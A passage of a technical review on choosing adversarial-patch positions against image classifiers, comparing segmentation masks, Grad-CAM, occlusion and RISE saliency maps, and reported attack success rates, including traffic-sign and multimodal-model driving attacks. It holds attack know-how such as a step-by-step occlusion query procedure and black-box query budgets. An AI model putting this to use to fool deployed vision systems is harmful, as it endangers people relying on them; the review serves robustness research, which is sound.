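The 50-pixel plate patch succeeds most often against ResNet-18 under all three placement rules, and its 63% success rate there with guided placement is the highest in the table. ResNet-18 was also one of the surrogates, so some of that 63% may come from patch content fitted to its architecture.

Results with a smaller patch support this suspicion. Pintor and colleagues optimised the patches only at 50 × 50 pixels. When Kimhi and colleagues shrink "plate" to 25 pixels, its success at random positions falls from 57% to 22% on ResNet-18, but only from 48% to 35% on MobileNet-V2. The advantage on ResNet-18 would disappear in this way if it depended on fine detail fitted to that network. Pintor and colleagues' own tests also support the suspicion, since their ten patches pushed 43.1% of images into the target class on ResNet-18, compared with 10.6% on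 Inception v3, which was not a surrogate.

The other two patches fit the explanation less well. At 50 pixels and random positions, "guitar" and "typewriter keyboard" both fool MobileNet-V2 slightly more often than ResNet-18, although MobileNet-V2 was not used to make them. Some networks are easier to fool than others. Counting how many of ResNet-18's errors were "plate" would help separate this effect from the patch's fit to the network, because a fitted patch should mostly produce its target class.

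Either way, this affects the success rate much more than it affects the gain from placement. With the 50-pixel plate patch, ResNet-18 gains 6 points over random placement, and the other three ImageNet networks also gain an average of 6.

### Masks that keep the attack off the object

*Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* (Luo, Bai and Zhao, 2020) places the patch where an attention map shows the attacked model to be most sensitive. Kimhi and colleagues mistakenly cite it as earlier work that used segmentation cues to keep patches away from salient regions. Karmon and colleagues did avoid the object, but they did so by placing the patch in the corners, without a mask.

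Better examples of separating an object from its background come from attacks that change many pixels slightly. In *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019), a small network draws a box around the object, and a white-box attack then alters the background. Inception v3's average confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002. The boxes were imperfect, so the attack also changed a few of the object's pixels, and a whole background is a far larger area to alter than a patch. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a finer way to separate foreground from background, using either a segmentation network or a prediction of where people will look.

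Masks can also keep an attack off the objects it targets when the attacked model is not a classifier. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) gives the example of changing only the road in a street scene so that a segmentation network mislabels the cars. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) studies patches that don't overlap the objects a detector should find. Like Brown and colleagues, it attributes part of a patch's success against classifiers to each image getting only one label. Segmentation-guided placement relies instead on covering the object, so it should help least when the patch works mainly by adding evidence for another class.

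### Newer segmentation models

Recent attacks use more capable segmentation tools, though mostly to make the patch look plausible or hard to notice. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attacks traffic-sign classifiers with a patch that runs along the sign's edge. It finds the sign with the Segment Anything Model, which was trained on 1.1 billion masks and outlines whatever a user marks with a point or a box. The model sometimes included outlines of text or symbols inside the sign, so the method keeps only the largest outer contour and fills it in. It then makes a slightly smaller and a slightly larger copy of this shape, and the patch fills the ring between them.

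Ji and colleagues chose the edge of the sign for stealth, because drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle. The attack reached success rates of up to 90%, but they used the sign classifiers' gradients to train a network that generates the patch content. The content may be making up for a poor position, so the result doesn't show that the edge is a good position in general. It would be hard to check this by testing the same content in different places, as PatchMap did, because the patch is shaped to fit one outline.

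*PhysPatch* (2025) attacks driving systems built on multimodal language models. It divides the scene into regions with a tool called Set-of-Mark, has GPT-4o pick a suitable one, and builds the initial patch mask around that region's centre. Random placement often puts a patch where nobody could physically attach it, and this method is meant to avoid that.

*OmniPatch* (2026) is closer to Kimhi and colleagues' method, although it targets segmentation networks. It takes the mask of a chosen class, expands it by a few pixels, and rules out positions where the patch would extend past the edge of the image. It then picks one of the remaining positions at random, weighting them by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is at each pixel. Kimhi and colleagues instead look for the pixels where the network is most certain that there is an object.

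None of these attacks shows whether a better segmentation model would improve placement against an ImageNet classifier. Kimhi and colleagues tested only DeepLab and acknowledge that newer models might give a stronger or weaker signal. Segment Anything would not be a direct replacement because it has no background class from which to compute S. It can outline objects far outside the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, but it outlines whatever the user points to, so an attacker would first have to decide which of its many masks covers the object the classifier labels. Ji and colleagues could identify the object from the annotations in their traffic-sign data, but an attacker with an arbitrary photograph has no such annotations.

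## Placing the patch with a saliency or attention map

A segmentation mask shows where an object is, but a classifier may rely on only part of the object, such as a dog's head. A saliency map estimates which part matters for a given class, and the attacker can put the patch where the map is highest. This idea is older than PatchMap. Kimhi and colleagues report that PS-GAN, a 2019 attack that generates natural-looking patches, used saliency maps to find high-impact regions.

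Papers on adversarial patches often call saliency maps "attention maps". The term usually refers to the output of Grad-CAM, a saliency method first built for convolutional networks. The name is confusing because attention inside a vision transformer is something else.

### Maps computed from gradients

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. *Jujutsu* (2021), a defence that uses such a map to find patches, writes it as

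M_j(x) = ∂F(x)_j / ∂x

where F(x)_j is the model's score for class j on image x. A large value means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. Neighbouring pixels can have very different values, so the single highest one is a poor guide to a region. The defence therefore replaces each value with the average of its surroundings before it looks for the peak. An attacker gets a similar smoothing by adding up the values inside a patch-sized window, as in segmentation-guided placement.

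Grad-CAM works with regions from the start. The last convolutional layer of a network holds many channels, each a coarse grid of numbers that responds to a different kind of pattern. In ResNet-50, a 224 × 224 image gives a 7 × 7 grid. Grad-CAM first gives each channel k a weight for the chosen class c:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ over (i, j) of ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

Here A_k(i, j) is the channel's value in cell (i, j), y_c is the score for class c before the network turns scores into probabilities, and Z is the number of cells. The weight is the channel's average effect on the class score. The map is then

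L(i, j) = max(0, Σ over k of α_k × A_k(i, j))

Suppose there are two channels with weights 0.5 and -0.3. A cell with values 4 and 2 gets 2.0 - 0.6 = 1.4. A cell with values 1 and 5 gets 0.5 - 1.5 = -1.0, which the formula sets to zero. The last step stretches the grid to the size of the image.

The attacker also has to choose which class to compute the map for. A map for the correct class marks the evidence that a patch could hide, while a map for the target class marks regions that already slightly resemble the target. If nothing in the photograph resembles the target, the second map may be almost useless for placing the patch.

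### Maps computed from queries

Both gradient methods need the weights of the model they explain. Occlusion maps, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014, need only its scores. The attacker covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the score of the correct class falls. For a 224 × 224 image and a 50 × 50 patch, one version goes like this:

1. Submit the clean image and note the score of the correct class, say 0.90.
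2. Paste a plain grey 50 × 50 square into the top left corner and submit the result. If the score is 0.88, the drop for this position is 0.02.
3. Move the square 29 pixels to the right and repeat. Seven positions span the width exactly.
4. Do the same for seven rows, which gives 49 drops. Over the dog's head the score might fall to 0.35, a drop of 0.55. Over a distracting second object it might rise, which makes the drop negative.
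5. Put the patch where the drop is largest.

This takes 50 queries, one for the clean image and 49 for the covered ones. Moving the square two pixels at a time, as PatchMap did with its patches, would take 7,745 queries, and moving it one pixel at a time would take 30,626. The method loses most of its usefulness with label-only access, because the label doesn't show when covering a region almost changes the prediction.

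An attacker who already has a finished patch could use the same 50 queries to test the patch itself, which would measure its effect directly. The grey square makes more sense when the attacker has not yet made the patch's content, or when the attack consists only of covering part of the image, as in a search that places a plain grey rectangle.

RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues published in 2018, covers many regions at once. It draws random masks, hides the masked parts of the image, and submits each result. A pixel's importance is the average score over the images in which that pixel stayed visible:

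S(λ) = (1 / (N × p)) × Σᵢ f(x * Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

where λ is a pixel, Mᵢ the i-th of N masks, f the score of the class, and p the average share of the image that a mask leaves visible. Each mask costs one query, and a clear map usually takes several thousand. DTU's *Optimizing masking-based XAI for enhanced interpretability of deep learning models*, from the Technical University of Denmark, points out that many of these random masks may be redundant. It also describes masking methods that optimise the masks with back-propagation instead of sampling them. Those need gradients, so masking alone doesn't make a saliency map gradient-free.

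| Map | Access needed to the model it explains | Cost for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Weights | One forward pass and part of a backward pass |
| Occlusion map | Scores | One query per position, plus one for the clean image |
| RISE | Scores | One query per mask |

These requirements concern the model that the map explains, which doesn't have to be the attacked one. An attacker can compute any of the four on a surrogate model without access to the attacked model. Grad-CAM on a surrogate therefore counts as gradient-free placement, even though it uses the surrogate's gradients. The attacker assumes that both classifiers rely on the same parts of the image.

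### High, random and low saliency compared

In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) tested whether a patch works better on the most salient spot in an image. They expected it to, because a patch there would hide the strongest evidence for the correct class and replace it with evidence for the target class.

They drew 100 target classes at random from ImageNet's 1,000 and made one universal patch for each, following Brown and colleagues' method. They made and tested the patches on the same ResNet-50, and also used its gradients to compute a saliency map for each image's own class. They placed patches at the point of highest saliency, at a random position or at the point of lowest saliency. They applied these three rules both when making a patch and when testing it, which gives nine combinations.

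Some target classes were far easier to reach than others. Patches for "gas mask" succeeded on up to 98% of images, and patches for "alp" on as few as 2%. Fendley and colleagues therefore report results separately for the 15 strongest, middle 15 and 15 weakest target classes. Their success rate appears to be the share of images the model assigns to the target class. They describe a test set of 512 images, but every rate they give for a single class is a multiple of 1/128, so this experiment probably used 128 images.

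For patches made at random positions, placing the patch at the most salient position instead of a random one raised the success rate from 94.8% to 96.0% in the strongest group, from 84.2% to 89.7% in the middle group and from 34.9% to 42.7% in the weakest. Fendley and colleagues call the gain slight and not statistically significant, and conclude that attackers can skip the saliency map.

That suits the strongest patches better than the others. From the strongest patches to the weakest, the better position adds 1.2, 5.6 and 7.8 percentage points to the success rate. The difference is partly a ceiling effect, because a patch that already succeeds on 94.8% of images can gain at most 5.2 points. As a share of failures turned into successes, the gains are 22%, 35% and 12%, which puts the middle group first. Placement still adds the most fooled images when the patch is weak.

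The conclusion about significance also looks too broad. Fendley and colleagues report how much the rates vary between the 15 classes in each group, which is enough for a rough check. If the rates at salient and random positions were independent samples, the middle group's gain would be about 3.6 times its standard error, which is unlikely to be chance. For the strongest and weakest groups, the ratio is about 1.4, which could easily be chance. Comparing the rates class by class would be more sensitive, because the same patches are tested at both salient and random positions, but this requires the rates for each class.

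Placing the patch in a low-saliency area changes the results more than placing it in a high-saliency area. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for the middle group and then for the weakest.

| Where the patch was during training | Tested at highest saliency | Tested at a random position | Tested at lowest saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest saliency | 88.8 / 47.5 | 82.1 / 34.3 | 73.3 / 23.8 |
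| Random position | 89.7 / 42.7 | 84.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 23.8 |
| Lowest saliency | 72.9 / 25.6 | 65.3 / 18.8 | 88.5 / 49.7 |

In the weakest group, a patch made at random positions succeeds on 23.8% of images when placed at the least salient point and 42.7% when placed at the most salient. Moving the patch from the least salient point to a random one provides more than half of that gain, so avoiding the least salient areas helps such a patch more than finding the most salient point.

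The bottom row goes against the original hypothesis. Patches made for the least salient points work very well at those points, and in the weakest group their 49.7% is the highest rate in the table. Moving them to a random position lowers the rate by 23 percentage points in the middle group and 31 in the weakest, far more than saliency adds in any group for a patch made at random positions. Fendley and colleagues therefore give priority to matching the patch's position in training and testing. The result also fits the success of Karmon and colleagues' universal patches in the corner of the image. Patches may work well in low-saliency areas because these are often plain background, so the optimiser has fewer kinds of surroundings to deal with, but the experiment doesn't test this.

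### From white-box maps to gradient-free ones

Fendley and colleagues used the attacked model's own gradients and measured gains of 1 to 8 points. A surrogate's gradient map can at best approximate theirs, so there is little reason to expect it to gain more. Their result is not an upper limit for occlusion maps, which measure the effect of covering a whole square, as a patch does, rather than the effect of a small change to a pixel.

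The advice about training applies here unchanged, because it concerns how the attacker makes the patch's content. An attacker who plans to place patches using a map should train them at positions chosen by the same map. This isn't possible with ready-made patches, such as those in ImageNet-Patch.

At random positions, Kimhi and colleagues' 50-pixel patches fooled a ResNet-50 on 32% to 39% of images, close to the 34.9% for Fendley and colleagues' weakest group. Segmentation-guided placement raised Kimhi and colleagues' rate by 4 to 7 points, and white-box saliency raised Fendley and colleagues' rate by 7.8. The comparison is loose because the two experiments count success differently, with Kimhi and colleagues accepting any wrong class, but it suggests that access to the gradients gave the attacker very little advantage over segmentation here.

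Patch size is another reason to consider placement. Fendley and colleagues found that size affected success more than rotation or location did, and that success fell sharply once the patch's side was less than 30% of the image's side. On a 224 × 224 image, that threshold is 67 pixels, and most placement experiments use patches of 50 or 25 pixels. Universal patches succeed less often at those sizes, which leaves more failures that a better position could correct.

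### Trading saliency for camouflage

A salient position has a drawback for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, because people tend to look at the same places. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, an attack that makes nearly invisible patches, look for a compromise. They start from the Grad-CAM map J of the correct class, computed on the attacked model, and divide it by an estimate of how easily a person would notice a change at each pixel:

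G(i, j) = Σ over the patch window of J / Sens, with Sens = 1 / (σ + λ)

Here σ measures how much the image varies around the pixel, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by Sens is the same as multiplying by σ + λ, so the rule favours regions that are both salient and textured. For example, ignoring λ, a smooth forehead with J = 0.9 and σ = 0.05 scores 0.045 per pixel, and a patterned collar with J = 0.5 and σ = 0.30 scores 0.15, so the patch goes on the collar. σ is based on the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation to keep patches off straight horizontal and vertical edges, where changes are easy to see.

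The patch starts as a copy of the pixels it covers. Gradient steps then push the image towards the target class, without changing any pixel's base colour, until the target's probability reaches 0.9 or the attack has taken 1,000 steps. With "toaster" as the target class and patches of 84 × 84 pixels (14% of the image), the attack succeeded on 99.1% to 99.6% of images across four classifiers. In a study, 28 participants picked out the patched image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for a simpler attack that only limits how much each pixel can change.

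These rates don't show how much the placement rule contributes. Dutta and Zhang vary the patch size, the penalty for visible changes and the update rule, but they report no success rate for the same patches at random positions. The placement rule would make little difference at this size, since Karmon and colleagues' method reached 100% on ResNet-50 and Swin Base without one in Dutta and Zhang's tests. A comparison with patches covering 2% of the image would be more useful, because Dutta and Zhang's attack succeeded on only 72.2% of images at that size.

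An attack on Swin Base takes about 19 seconds per image, and Dutta and Zhang attribute most of the overhead to sliding the window across the map. Because G is a sum over a window, the summed-area table that speeds up segmentation-guided placement would also work here.

Dutta and Zhang also checked where Grad-CAM peaks once the patch is in place. The peak was outside the patch on 53.7% of attacked images for ResNet-50 and 81.3% for Swin Base. This agrees with what Karmon and colleagues saw on their gradient maps. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the placement rule favors texture at the expense of some saliency, so the peak may have been outside the patch's area before the attack.

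A second version of the attack does not need white-box access. It takes the Grad-CAM map from a surrogate ResNet-50, so choosing the position requires no queries to the attacked model. The patch's content is still optimized with gradients, first for 400 steps on the surrogate and then for 200 steps with natural evolution strategies, which estimates the attacked model's gradient from its scores on many slightly altered images. This second stage takes up to 12,000 queries, or 60 per step. On 500 images per model, the attack caused errors on 97% for VGG13, 95% for MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, 94% for SqueezeNet and 89% for EfficientNet. Again, there is no comparison with another position, and optimizing the content with so many queries could make up for a mediocre one.

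In *POSES*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) also apply explainable AI, the field that saliency maps come from, to patch attacks. Their stated goals are efficiency and stealthiness.

### Grad-CAM on a surrogate

*Seeing Isn't Believing* compares positions and reports very large effects. The attack computes a Grad-CAM map for the target class, rather than the correct one, on a surrogate ResNet-50 and centres the patch on the map's peak. A generator network then turns an ordinary picture, the seed, into a patch. Training rewards the generator when the attacked model predicts the target class and penalises it when the patch differs too much from the seed.

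The work describes the attack as purely black-box, but this is true only of choosing the patch's position, which uses only the surrogate. As described, generating the patch's content requires white-box access, because the training procedure updates the generator with the gradient of a loss that contains the attacked model's output, and the work gives no method for estimating that gradient from queries.

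The table shows the reported success rates in per cent on ImageNet for random, central and Grad-CAM placement, in that order.

| Attacked model | 32 × 32 patch | 64 × 64 patch |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 29.5 / 91.5 / 99.7 | 14.6 / 79.7 / 99.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 / 4.8 / 97.8 | 8.7 / 50.5 / 100.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.7 / 96.7 / 98.4 | 87.9 / 79.9 / 100.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 22.3 / 98.0 / 33.4 | 27.6 / 83.9 / 99.9 |
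| ViT-L/16 | 22.3 / 65.9 / 95.4 | 44.2 / 67.9 / 99.9 |
| Swin-B/16 | 6.7 / 67.8 / 99.3 | 19.6 / 81.9 / 99.8 |

Grad-CAM placement beats random placement by 11 to 96 points, while the largest gain in Fendley and colleagues' experiment, for patches made at random positions, was under 8. Several results in the table suggest that position alone doesn't explain the difference. On DenseNet-121, the larger patch does worse than the smaller one at both random and central positions. On ResNet-50, a small patch succeeds on 4.8% of images at the centre and 97.8% at the Grad-CAM peak, although Gu and colleagues found that ResNets are most vulnerable at the centre. The surrogate is also a ResNet-50, so the map for that row may come from the attacked model itself.

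*Seeing Isn't Believing* reports three different figures for random placement of a 64 × 64 patch on ViT-B/16. The preprint gives 87.9% in its main results and 97.9% in a separate table for what appears to be the same setting, while the appendix to the later workshop version gives 57.9%. Grad-CAM placement scores 99.99% each time, so its advantage over random placement is 2, 12 or 42 points, depending on which figure is right.

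In another result from the same appendix, however, position makes almost no difference, and Grad-CAM comes last. When the generator trains only to produce the target class, with no penalty for differing from the seed, success on ViT-B/16 is 75.6% at the centre, 74.4% at random positions and 73.8% at the Grad-CAM peak. It is hard to see why penalties meant to keep the patch realistic would both raise success to nearly 100% and make success depend on position.

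A mismatch between training and testing may explain at least some of the gap. The published training procedure always puts the patch at the Grad-CAM peak. If the generator was tested at random and central positions without being trained on them, those positions would be at a disadvantage. Fendley and colleagues' patches lost up to 31 points from such a mismatch. A fair test would train a separate generator for each placement rule, but *Seeing Isn't Believing* doesn't make clear whether it did.

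Its second experiment, on German traffic signs, uses images in which the sign roughly fills the centre. Random placement again does badly, with success rates from 1.3% to 36.3%. In three of the six comparisons, Grad-CAM placement beats central placement by about two percentage points or less, so an attacker who knows the sign is in the middle gains little from a saliency map. In the other three, Grad-CAM's lead is 21 to 48 points.

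## Why the maps miss the most damaging position

Masks and saliency maps usually beat a random position by a few percentage points, while the best position beats it by far more. The share of the possible gain that a placement rule captures is

(g - r) / (b - r)

where r is the success rate at a random position, g the rate with the rule, and b the best-position success rate. The table applies this to segmentation-guided placement on ResNet-50, using the rates that Kimhi and colleagues report.

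| Patch | Random | Guided | Best position | Share of the gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 px | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 16% |
| Guitar, 50 px | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 6% |
| Guitar, 25 px | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 5% |
| Plate, 25 px | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 3% |

These shares are approximate, partly because the rates are rounded to whole percentage points. A gain of 2 points could be anything from 1 to 3, and the 3% share anything from 2% to 5%. Kimhi and colleagues measured the best positions on 2,000 images and may have used a different set for the guided rates. This matters little, because with about 1,500 correctly classified images, the 84% has a standard error of one point. Even if the 84% came from the 50-image pilot and the true rate were 72%, the mask would capture only 21% of the gain.

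A more serious caveat is that reaching 84% takes up to 7,744 queries per image, one for each position in the sweep. Some of these successes probably depend on chance details of one patch and one photograph, which no mask could predict. One could count them in PatchMap's stored results by checking, for each image, whether the guitar patch also succeeds at the plate patch's best position. If it often fails there, much of the gap is out of reach for any rule that ignores the patch's content.

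### Ties inside the object

Segmentation-guided placement looks for the window with the most object in it. When the object is larger than the patch, many windows contain nothing but object, and their sums are almost equal. Take a 5 × 5 pixel image in which the central 3 × 3 pixels belong to the object, with S = 1 there and S = 0 elsewhere. A 2 × 2 patch fits in 16 positions, with these sums:

| Top edge of the patch | Left edge in column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
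|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Four positions tie at 4. If the object is an animal whose head is its top right pixel, in row 2 and column 4, only one of the four positions covers the head. A program that scans from the top left and keeps the first maximum would choose row 2, column 2, and miss the head.

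At realistic sizes there are far more ties. A 50 × 50 patch fits inside a 150 × 150 object in 101 × 101 = 10,201 positions, a third of all its possible positions in the image. A real network's probabilities are never exactly 1, so tiny differences between them determine which of these positions is chosen. These differences only reflect the segmentation network's confidence that a pixel isn't background. That confidence is usually lowest near an outline, so the patch probably ends up towards the middle of a large object, such as on a dog's flank.

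The example maps that Kimhi and colleagues show for ResNet-18 fit this account. Most of the most damaging positions lie on the object, but they leave much of it uncovered. Finding the object therefore rules out many less damaging positions without identifying the most damaging one.

### Distinctive parts and spare evidence

Classifiers rely on some parts of an object more than others. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) blacked out one part at a time and checked whether the network stayed confident of the object's class. The wheel mattered most for bicycles, the door and wheel for cars, and the head for cats. The paper suggests that networks rely more on parts that are visible in most photographs of a class and look much the same each time. Photographs of cats and dogs are often close-ups that leave out the body, which would explain why the head matters so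 much.

A segmentation mask doesn't show which parts of an object matter to the classifier, since a pixel on the tail can score as high as one on the face. A saliency map might show this, but that isn't always enough, because many images contain more evidence than the classifier needs. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) defines a minimal sufficient explanation as a minimal set of regions that keeps at least 90% of the classifier's confidence in the full image when the rest is black or heavily blurred.

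*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search of 5,000 ImageNet images, each divided into a 7 × 7 grid, for sets of cells that are almost enough on their own for the classifier's original answer. About 80% of the images had such a set containing at most 20% of the pixels. About 30% had more than one, even when any two sets could share no more than one cell. In those images, covering one set leaves another that is almost enough, so a patch on the most important region may achieve little by hiding it. Most of the damage then has to come from what the patch adds. A 50 × 50 patch is also too small to cover a set that takes up 20% of the image, which is about four times the patch's area.

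### Objects that the segmentation network has no class for

PASCAL VOC's 20 classes are people, six kinds of animal, seven kinds of vehicle and six household items. They cover ImageNet's many dog breeds well, but not its jellyfish, daisies, hatchets or bell peppers. A network trained on PASCAL VOC should label most of these objects as background. When it does, S is close to zero across the image, and small errors in the segmentation determine where the patch goes.

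Kimhi and colleagues don't report results separately for images with and without a VOC object. Suppose the mask did no better than random placement on half of the images. To produce the overall gain of 7 points for the 50-pixel plate patch, it would have to gain 14 points on the other half. That would still be less than a third of the 45-point gap between random and best positions, if the gap were the same in both halves. Missing classes could explain part of the shortfall but probably not most of it.

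An attacker could fix this problem by training on ImageNet-S, a collection of object outlines for ImageNet photographs that covers more than 900 of the 1,000 classes, but the ties inside large objects would remain.

Kimhi and colleagues also compared segmentation confidence with the drop in the classifier's confidence at each position. The two correlated strongly only where segmentation confidence was above about 0.2, and the correlation was strongest for small patches. Below that level, segmentation confidence is a poor predictor of which positions are more damaging, so it is almost no help in choosing a position on an image that scores low everywhere.

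Even above 0.2, the correlation is of limited use for placement, because the rule picks only from the top of the range, where S is close to 1. A score that rises from 0.2 on the grass to 0.9 on the dog can correlate well with damage and still not distinguish the dog's head from its back. This would explain why the mask captures so little of the gain for 25-pixel patches, although the correlation is stronger for smaller patches.

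### Evidence in the background

Classifiers use the background, which segmentation-guided placement treats as worthless. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, using nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified 82.3% of the images correctly when the new background came from the same class as the object, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Across five ImageNet-trained networks, this drop in accuracy ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points. Classifiers trained on the nine classes needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly.

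Newer networks behave similarly. Bersch, Tran and Roig tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, in *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026). Showing the object alone on a black, white or noisy background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. With the object removed and the hole filled in, six representative models still named the correct class for 13.3% of images on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

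However, a patch that only hides some background probably does little damage. Replacing the whole background with one from a random class lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 6 points, and a 50 × 50 patch covers 5% of the image. The effect of hiding background is therefore too small to explain the 38-point gap between guided placement and the best position for the plate patch.

The content an attacker adds to the background can matter much more. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class while the object remained in full view. Like the best-position rate, this figure counts a success if any of many candidates worked. But the best insect background alone fooled a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes for 52% of objects that weren't insects.

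Bersch and colleagues looked for an explanation of such errors inside one transformer, ViT-B/16. They found that it misclassified some images even though many of the tokens pointed to the object's class. A rule that re-ranked the classes using the individual tokens raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images used to develop it. Most of the lost accuracy, however, came from images in which few tokens pointed to the object's class.

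### Patches that don't need to cover anything

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, put 64 × 64 pixel patches in the top left corner of ImageNet photographs, to keep them off the main object. With white-box access, they optimised each patch's content for its image and a random target class. VGG19, a convolutional network, assigned the target class to 99.98% of the 50,000 images. A segmentation mask would rank that corner among the worst positions in most photographs.

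These patches are larger and much stronger than the ones in PatchMap, so their success doesn't show that the corner is a good place for a ready-made patch. But like the corner patches of Karmon and colleagues, they succeed without covering the object, so the object's outline is a poor guide to where they work.

The strength of the evidence a patch adds also varies with the classes involved. In Karmon and colleagues' tests with valid pixel values, the "baseball" patch made the classifier label 98% of banana photographs as baseballs, while the "volcano" patch made it label only 6% as volcanoes. They suggest that a small patch can imitate a class with a distinctive local texture more easily than one defined by its overall shape. A weak patch may need to hide part of the banana when a strong one would not, but a segmentation mask gives both the same position.

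### Whether saliency maps show what the classifier uses

Some saliency maps contain little information about the classifier they come from. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the trained weights of networks such as Inception v3 with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as its weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map throughout, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, so an attacker who used them might be choosing a position based mostly on the edges in the photograph.

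Adebayo and colleagues' second test compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones, and plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed again. However, the results depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the weight test on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determines the label, and Guided Backpropagation passes, as plain gradients do. Even a method that passes may not help an attacker, since its map can change with the weights and still peak in the wrong place.

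A stricter test removes the regions of an image from most to least salient and records how quickly the classifier loses confidence. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applies this test to a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When the regions were replaced with black, average confidence during removal was 0.347 for Grad-CAM's order and 0.355 for a random order, so the map looked almost useless. When the transformer was made to ignore the regions instead, the figures were 0.336 and 0.512, and the same map looked good. The classifier was right on only 57% of test scans, so the exact numbers may not carry over to ImageNet.

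The general difficulty does apply to patches, because how important a region appears depends on what replaces it, and an adversarial patch is very different from a black square. A map could pass every removal test and still be a poor guide to where a particular patch works best.

Researchers also have no correct map to compare against, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a classifier uses. Many evaluations use the object's outline instead. As *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, this penalises an accurate map whenever the classifier relies on the surroundings. Using the outline also favours maps that resemble a segmentation mask, which an attacker can get without a surrogate classifier.

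Scores that don't use outlines can also mislead. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) made a map that was 0.5 at every pixel except two. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, this meaningless map did about as well as real ones on two common scores. A good published score is therefore weak evidence that a map will help place a patch.

The maps are also coarse. In Grad-CAM's 7 × 7 grid, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so a 10 × 10 patch fits inside one cell in 23 × 23 = 529 ways. Smoothly enlarging the map gives these positions different scores but adds no new information from the classifier. Domeniconi and colleagues' own method sharpens the map using earlier layers of the network, where the grid may be 56 × 56, but they designed it to explain predictions and didn't test it on patches.

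### A map of the clean image

Even a perfect explanation of the original photograph would leave out part of what the attacker needs, because pasting the patch changes what the network responds to. Suppose a unit detects plate rims and outputs max(0, z), where z measures how well a region matches a rim. In a region of sky, z might be -1, so the output is 0. The gradient is also 0, because a slightly larger z would still give 0. The unit therefore contributes nothing to a gradient map, or to Grad-CAM, which multiplies each channel's weight by the channel's output. Pasting the plate patch there might raise z to 6, and the unit would then add strong evidence for "plate" that no map of the clean image shows.

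An occlusion map made with a grey square would miss the plate detector too, because a grey square has no rim.

Subramanya and colleagues pasted ordinary targeted patches covering 8% of the image into the corner and found that, on average, 76% of the total Grad-CAM value for the target class fell inside the patch. On ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 the shares were 62% and 71%. *Vax-a-Net* (2020) shows the same shift in a single photograph of a great white shark with a patch for "wallaby". The classifier predicts "wallaby", and Grad-CAM's map for that class is centred on the patch, but its map for "shark" still highlights the visible part of the shark.

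Computing the map again after pasting the patch wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Subramanya and colleagues also optimised patches to stay out of the Grad-CAM map. These patches still produced the target class on 78% of images, and less than 7% of the map's total fell inside them.

### Positions that an attacker can't use

All of this assumes that the attacker can edit the image file and paste a patch anywhere. Someone with a printed sticker can't attach it to the sky or to a moving animal, and may not be able to reach the object at all, so the best position in a photograph may not be available to them.

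The position also changes with the camera. When the viewpoint changes, a sticker on a car stays on the same part of the car, but a poster on the wall behind it shifts relative to the car and may disappear from view. Fendley and colleagues stress that an attacker can choose where to put the patch in a scene but can't control the camera's pose. When they trained patches to work over a wider range of rotations, the patches did better on average but worse at their best angles.

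Distance can matter more than placement. A sticker that spans 50 pixels at two metres spans about 25 at four. In Kimhi and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, shrinking the plate patch by that much weakened the attack by 25 points, far more than guided placement adds. The comparison is rough, because in a real scene the object would shrink as well.

Lighting and perspective change the patch's colours and shape too. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) notes that ordinary adversarial noise loses its effect under different camera angles, rotations and lighting. PatchMap includes none of these effects. Its patches are flat squares aligned with the image's edges, and Kimhi and colleagues list rotation, perspective and lighting as effects still to be added. They cite REAP, a road-sign benchmark that adjusts each patch to the angle and lighting of the sign.

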